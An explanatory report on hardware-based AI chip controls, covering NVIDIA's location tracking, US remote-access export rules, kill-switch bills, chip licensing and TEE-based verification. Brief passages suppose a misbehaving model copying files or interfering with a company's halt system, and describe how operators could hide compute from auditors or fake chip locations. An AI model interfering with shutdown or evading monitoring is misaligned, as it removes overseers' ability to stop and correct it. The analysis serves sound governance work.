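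The tool estimates location from server data and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The optional version timed signals between the GPU and NVIDIA's own servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compared its accuracy to that of locating a computer by its IP address, which usually gets the country right but often gets the city wrong. CSET's figure of 20 miles is for ping-based verification in general, so Fleet Intelligence may well be less accurate, particularly where NVIDIA has no server nearby.

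The agent runs on a machine that the operator controls, and a dishonest operator could alter what ordinary software reports, so the GPU's own signed response is more useful evidence. But Voltgrid News reports that, according to NVIDIA, attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. If so, the Hopper chips in earlier servers would have only the weaker software reports, although Hopper supports attestation for confidential computing. Voltgrid News also says that a well-funded adversary might be able to fake a chip's location.

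NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, enough to fill about 12,500 eight-GPU servers. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That estimate is very uncertain because it infers undetected smuggling from detected cases. The best reason to make the tool compulsory is that the operators who signed up voluntarily are the least likely to be smugglers.

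NVIDIA may already have applied a softer version of the rule. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The new requirement also matters to American firms with branches in the region. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia.

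The location data is for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA describes customers verifying their own products for those audits, and hasn't said whether BIS would see the data at other times. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites, which would help because Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

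Fleet Intelligence has no kill switch to turn a chip off, according to NVIDIA (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*). BIS also can't use the service to find out who is renting a GPU or what they are running on it.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A company in China can rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them. The chips pass every location check because they stay where they should be. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

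*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, so it applies at once, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it.

A seller now needs a government licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong). A company counts as based there if it or its parent company has its headquarters there, so the rule also covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

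This licence is a legal permission on file in Washington and is unrelated to the signed licences in Petrie's designs. A chip sold without this permission works normally.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export controls use. For each chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. BIS adds up the chips across "linked data centers", meaning sites that work together as a single system. Three linked sites serving Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would have a total TPP of 14.2 million, which is over the threshold, although each site alone would be well under it.

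The rule is meant for customers who rent enough chips to train models or serve a very large number of users. A single inference server is about 1% of the threshold, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting one and running almost any current model on it.

The rule still applies to a chip after its first sale. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and later uses them to serve Chinese customers, the change of use can itself require a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions"; the calculated deadline is 17 February 2027. The rule also adds a location-based licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

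On 15 January, the Federal Register (2026) published conditions for selling certain advanced chips to buyers in China. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers.

Hardware does very little to enforce any of this. Attestation identifies a machine but not its user's parent company, so the operator has to rely on contracts, company registers and payment records. NVIDIA says it is applying the remote access rule worldwide and wants Congress to give the rule a firmer basis in statute.

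The same rule also removed the closest thing the United States had to a control on models, an export classification for model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the classification. Even in force, the classification would have controlled only the export of certain weights, not their use.

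### Rules about models in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act regulates models and the systems built from them, and leaves decisions about hardware to their developers. A developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A locked model would be one way to meet that duty, but the Act doesn't require attestation or any other specific method. The European Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

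For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. The button only has to stop that one system safely, not prevent the server from starting without approval.

China has something closer to an approved list of models. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Officials carry out these checks and server hardware does not enforce them, so an unregistered model runs on a Chinese server as well as a registered one. The measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

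China has no known rule requiring chips to report their location, and it has objected strongly to the American plans. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips contain location tracking and can be shut down remotely. The regulator offered no public evidence. Days later, Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that a senior American official had confirmed discussions about possible changes to chips' software or hardware, so the regulator had some reason to suspect that Washington wanted tracking.

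### Orders to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, concerns orders to shut down AI models. Unlike a server that needs a chip licence, a model subject to such orders keeps running until an official decides to stop it and the company running it obeys.

An order of this kind suits a model that one company keeps on its own servers, because the company can receive the order and has a system to carry it out. It would do little about weights that people have already downloaded or about a stolen server.

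Companies need their own means of carrying out such an order. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Oxford paper on traffic fingerprinting assumed that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, a GPU could still produce 70,000 tokens in 35 seconds, about as many as a short novel, but this is far quicker than waiting for a licence to lapse.

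The 35 seconds begin with the order, so they don't include the time someone takes to notice a problem and decide to act. The approved agent that starts copying files might have finished by then. The halt system also belongs to OpenAI and depends on OpenAI's software continuing to follow commands. It is reasonable protection against a misbehaving model or a staff mistake, provided the model can't interfere with it, but an outside regulator would still be relying on the company to use it.

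OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Of all the measures in force, these reviews come closest to authorising a workload, because people decide in advance which model may run and for whom. Company rules require OpenAI's employees to follow these decisions, but OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that its chips would block an unreviewed model.

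## The arguments for and against a mandate

Most public debate about compulsory chip controls is about where chips are, because the main bill in Congress covers location. A rule about what chips may compute would require much more of the hardware and its owners. Such a rule may reach Congress soon. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect.

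### When the papers say Singapore

The case for a mandate usually begins with smuggling. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, used to insist that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026). On 3 December he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips, if that figure is roughly right, would equal one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026, according to Tavenner. They would fill about 56,000 eight-chip servers.

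*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the hearings, got its chips. A newly registered Singapore owner took it over in November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules to block sales to companies with Chinese headquarters. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified NVIDIA cloud provider, although it had no customers and very little money. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without an export licence, because on paper it was Singaporean. NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other NVIDIA customers kept supplying it. Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nobody has said publicly how many went to China.

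A location check would have caught chips that moved to China, but not chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers from there. A list of approved models would have let all of these chips run any model on the list. An expiring chip licence would have been the most useful control. In June 2025 NVIDIA could stop its own sales to Megaspeed, but it could do nothing about the chips Megaspeed already had or bought from others. If those chips had needed licence renewals, the issuer could have refused to grant them. That power would also make mistakes more harmful, because a company blacklisted by mistake would lose the use of servers it had already paid for as well as its next order.

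Opponents can reply that the law was the weak point in this case. McGuire notes that export rules do not stop sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. One of Megaspeed's main suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Hardware can enforce only the rules as written, and an issuer following the law in 2023 would have had no reason to refuse Megaspeed a licence.

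The bill's Senate sponsors concede in a letter published by Senator Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof." Feldgoise's team at CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but he told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### Verification in place of inspection

Courts can punish a smuggler but can do little to a state that breaks a treaty. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that no agreement to restrict dangerous AI is viable without verification, because the temptation to cheat is extreme and grows if each side suspects the other. She wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

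Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, want governments to be able to verify an agreement without sending inspectors everywhere. They think governments now have to choose between leaving AI unsupervised and supervising it so closely that nobody has any privacy. Safety evaluations have a similar problem, because an outside auditor may need access to the model itself, the developer's most valuable property, and still can't be sure the developer didn't change the model afterwards. A chip that signed the result of a test could show that a particular model had passed without revealing anything else about it.

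Ammann and Dalrymple compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers were reluctant to buy because only sellers knew how far a car had travelled. The market thrived once sellers could prove the mileage.

This is a good argument for verification but a weaker one for a mandate that stops chips from working. An odometer records the distance but leaves the driver free to carry on. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a version of flexHEG that could also enforce limits, but they call enforcement optional. If a treaty's members responded to violations themselves, they could rely on recording alone, as in Cankaya's design, although that would not restrain a government that had decided to leave. Dalrymple originated the flexHEG idea, so the essay is partly a pitch for his own design, which nobody has built in full.

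### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The best-known dispute over feasibility is about location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, refused to support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" such as those in the Chip Security Act. In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that in private discussions of the technical safeguards, NVIDIA's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this".

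Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that NVIDIA never put anything in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked about his account, but other evidence supports it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software location verification "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already work on H100s. Reuters reported in 2025, from two unnamed sources, that Google was already tracking the location of its own AI chips. NVIDIA has since announced that overseas neoclouds must use its location tool.

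The SIA and Foster could both be right, because the SIA objected to compulsory mechanisms on the chip, whereas the bill's location measures, as Newsroom America describes them, also include data-centre inspections and company declarations. Neither was discussing chips that restrict which work they run.

| Mechanism | Positions | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | SIA calls it potentially infeasible; Foster says NVIDIA can do it | In use on NVIDIA chips, though a capable owner may be able to fake a location |
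| Licence to operate a chip | Foster plans to require one; his account of NVIDIA's words doesn't cover it | Paper designs |
| Approval of each model by the chip | Outside this dispute | A proof of concept on ordinary processors |

A location check only requires the chip to send a signed reply quickly. A chip that authorises its own work has to identify a model whose weights may be spread across eight accelerators, and someone must already have approved that model. The SIA's phrase would be a fair description of chips that approve models, though by late 2026 it was a poor description of location checks.

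Trade associations say location verification needs to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it becomes compulsory. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring the check on a few exports first and publishing how often it fails. NVIDIA's tool already runs on a large scale, but mostly for owners who presumably volunteered, so this use has tested its reliability more than its resistance to cheating.

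The SIA also calls the proposed features costly. For a chip licence, the extra circuits would probably cost less than what operators would spend on staff to manage renewals and on servers left idle when a renewal failed, since Petrie's circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100.

### Kill switches and foreign buyers

David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, rejected built-in kill switches and back doors in August 2025, as MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The denial came just after China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20 chip and demanded documents about an alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

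In that post, NVIDIA compared a kill switch to letting a car dealer apply the parking brake remotely if the dealer decided the owner shouldn't drive. It pointed out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It also cited the Clipper chip. Researchers found flaws in that chip that would have let outsiders tamper with the system, and the fact that officials had access was enough to damage users' confidence.

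Some of these arguments don't apply to the proposals in Congress. The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the draft bill excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, which are computers outside the data centre, so a medical scanner would probably be exempt. Clipper is also an imperfect comparison for a chip licence, because it gave officials a way to read private messages, whereas a licence needn't reveal any data.

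The parking brake is a better comparison. Under a licensing scheme, the brake would come on automatically unless the dealer kept renewing the driver's permission. A public design would answer NVIDIA's complaint about secret back doors, but the owner would still depend on someone else's decision.

NVIDIA's position has changed since the 2025 post, which accepted monitoring software that was optional and under the user's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the measures NVIDIA announced in November were a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. A location tool that a foreign cloud company has to use isn't optional in the way the 2025 post described, although it still can't switch a chip off.

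The two sides also disagree about how a mandate would affect sales. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check locations, but warns that a government mandate would give the impression that Washington controlled American AI products. Foreign customers might doubt the products' security and privacy as a result. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 in support of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expected greater buyer confidence to bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions". Both are predictions by interested parties or commentators, and neither has yet been tested under such a mandate.

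China suspected that Nvidia's H20 chips could be shut down remotely even though no mandate required it, so avoiding a mandate doesn't guarantee trust. But a compulsory licence under American control would confirm the suspicion. A hospital in Jakarta might see little difference between a secret off switch and one written into US law.

Supporters of hardware controls answer that the designs should be open and that control of them should be shared. Ammann and Dalrymple want independent researchers to examine the whole design for back doors. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open chip designs until she saw how many companies were backing them. She cites OpenTitan and Caliptra, and says some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

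She still regards the keys as the hardest part, because whoever can certify them can forge attestations. Several parties could share that power, or engineers could derive each chip's identity from tiny, random physical differences. These measures would help to show that nobody secretly controlled the chip, but they wouldn't settle who should control the licence. Requiring several governments to approve it would prevent any one of them from acting alone, but would risk the deadlocks that Petrie and colleagues' voting rules could produce.

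### Enforcing rules without reading conversations

Gloria Z thinks that many people wrongly accept mass surveillance as a "freedom tax" on AI safety. She proposes making rules about how a server handles requests instead of collecting the requests. In her scheme, a user's question would go through these steps:

1. The user's device checks the server's attestation and opens an encrypted connection to software inside a TEE.
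2. The software confirms that the user may use the service. If there is an age limit, a cryptographic proof can show that the user is old enough without giving a name.
3. The question passes through a safety filter. If the filter flags it, a second private AI system decides what to do.
4. The model answers, and the software adds a summary of the computing it used to a log that nobody can secretly alter.

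An auditor would examine the software and its attestation without reading any conversations. The same method could let outsiders check that a government wasn't using AI for surveillance, if the government agreed to the audit.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) allow enforcement without anyone reading users' questions, if the TEE is secure and the software works as described. An auditor could confirm that every question to a service had passed a filter without seeing any of the questions. Some information could still leak, since the timing and volume of requests can help identify a user.

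Somebody still has to decide what the filter blocks, and a TEE would protect a bad rule as well as a good one. A filter that blocked instructions for making nerve gas and one that blocked criticism of a minister could both produce valid attestations. Publishing the software would let citizens object to the second filter, but many filters are AI models, and reading the code around a model wouldn't show everything it blocked. Gloria Z also leaves open whether companies could keep their proprietary software secret without making it too hard to audit.

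A larger difficulty is that the attestation covers one service and not everything the chips do. An operator could run the filtered service for auditors and start another virtual machine without the filter. Gloria Z works through an example with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which the operator hides 1%:

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ hidden operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

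MIRI has proposed a treaty with a strict limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a model, which 100 GPUs would take 116 days to reach. If the same GPUs were used for hidden inference, they would fill about 12 servers and could start answering questions with a forbidden model immediately.

To close that gap, either every chip must refuse work without an approved attestation, or inspectors must account for the chips' time in some other way. Gloria Z suggests combining power readings, surprise tests and reruns of a sample of the work. If those checks weren't enough, a scheme that began by protecting users' privacy would end up requiring permission for everything an owner did with the chip. The privacy argument is much stronger for a filter on a public chatbot than for that kind of control.

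### Open models and small operators

A list of approved models would be hardest on people who depend on free ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted data centres for public cloud services, and 30 of those offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. The paper's author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that most countries can't train a leading model, so downloading and adapting one is among their few ways to avoid depending on foreign companies.

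Gomes would let weights circulate widely and apply hardware checks where the models run, under an international body similar to the IAEA. In effect, countries would accept controls on chips in exchange for access to models. He thinks that restricting downloads without offering an alternative would push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers.

That exchange becomes difficult once people change the models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A ministry that adapted the same model to its own language and laws would also change the weights, so a check that accepted only the original would reject both versions. A chip that accepted altered versions would run the unsafe one too, unless somebody reviewed each version first. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, had more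 than two million by 2025. Reviewing each one for just an hour would take 1,000 people about a year.

One measure Gomes lists is a cap on work without attestation. Small operators could run unapproved models up to a limit, much like the small-cluster exemption in flexHEG. But the limit would need constant revision. He quotes a finding that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of that fall, so a cap that seemed strict in 2022 would have allowed far more work, both useful and harmful, by late 2024.

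Renewals would also burden small companies more than large ones. Operators with one server and operators with 10,000 would both need someone to deal with a failed licence at night, but the small operator would have far fewer people to share the job.

Those who control approvals could also limit competition. If a regulator relied on the leading AI companies to judge which models were safe, they would have a say in whether businesses could run a free alternative to their products. The list of permanently allowed work that Petrie and colleagues suggest would limit this power, but only for models already on it.

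### Positions short of a mandate

Gloria Z has the most confidence in voluntary adoption. Companies are already building attested inference because customers want privacy, and she hopes regulators can add their checks to those products. Ammann and Dalrymple think no company has the skills, money and incentives to build the hardware they want, and that the market will underfund it as it underfunds cybersecurity. Customers will pay for protection from a cloud company that might look at their data, but Gloria Z admits that a company gains little by making its system strong enough to resist a state, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Companies will probably keep supplying attestation, but they have much less reason to supply chips that resist tampering by their owners.

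Voluntary controls also leave the seller to supervise its own sales. NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to Huang, according to Stanciuc. After the hearings, McGuire warned of the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also blamed the government for letting Huang put profits ahead of national security.

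Purchasing rules would rely on financial incentives instead of compulsion. Petrie has suggested giving owners who install licensing firmware favourable treatment in future chip purchases. A government could also rent only attested servers for its own work, which would give suppliers a reason to make attestations easier to validate. This would raise standards among companies that want government contracts, but it wouldn't affect smugglers, who don't bid for them.

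Export incentives reach further, because they give foreign buyers something in return for accepting the control. Ammann and Dalrymple propose widely exporting chips that carry verification hardware, together with models that run only on those chips. For verifying location, CSET recommends that the Commerce Department initially accept any method that meets its four criteria. These incentives work only while the approved route is easier than alternatives such as buying uncontrolled chips from a smuggler or a Chinese manufacturer.

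Ammann and Dalrymple don't ask for a mandate yet. They propose a public research programme of about $30 million over three years, modelled on the projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or run by a non-profit created for the purpose. It would produce a prototype that worked in realistic conditions, and industry would take over from there. This timetable fits poorly with their claim that the data centres companies build over the next few years will hold most of the world's future AI hardware, because a programme that started in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2029, before any manufacturer had put the design into a product.

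CSIS reports that the draft Chip Security Act puts off stricter controls, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. This hasn't satisfied the bill's opponents. Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urges Congress to pass the annual defence bill without harming the AI chip industry, while the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* urges Congress to adopt the location requirement. McGuire expects three export-control measures to pass by the end of the year, including two that would not make chips check what they are running: the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the limits on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.
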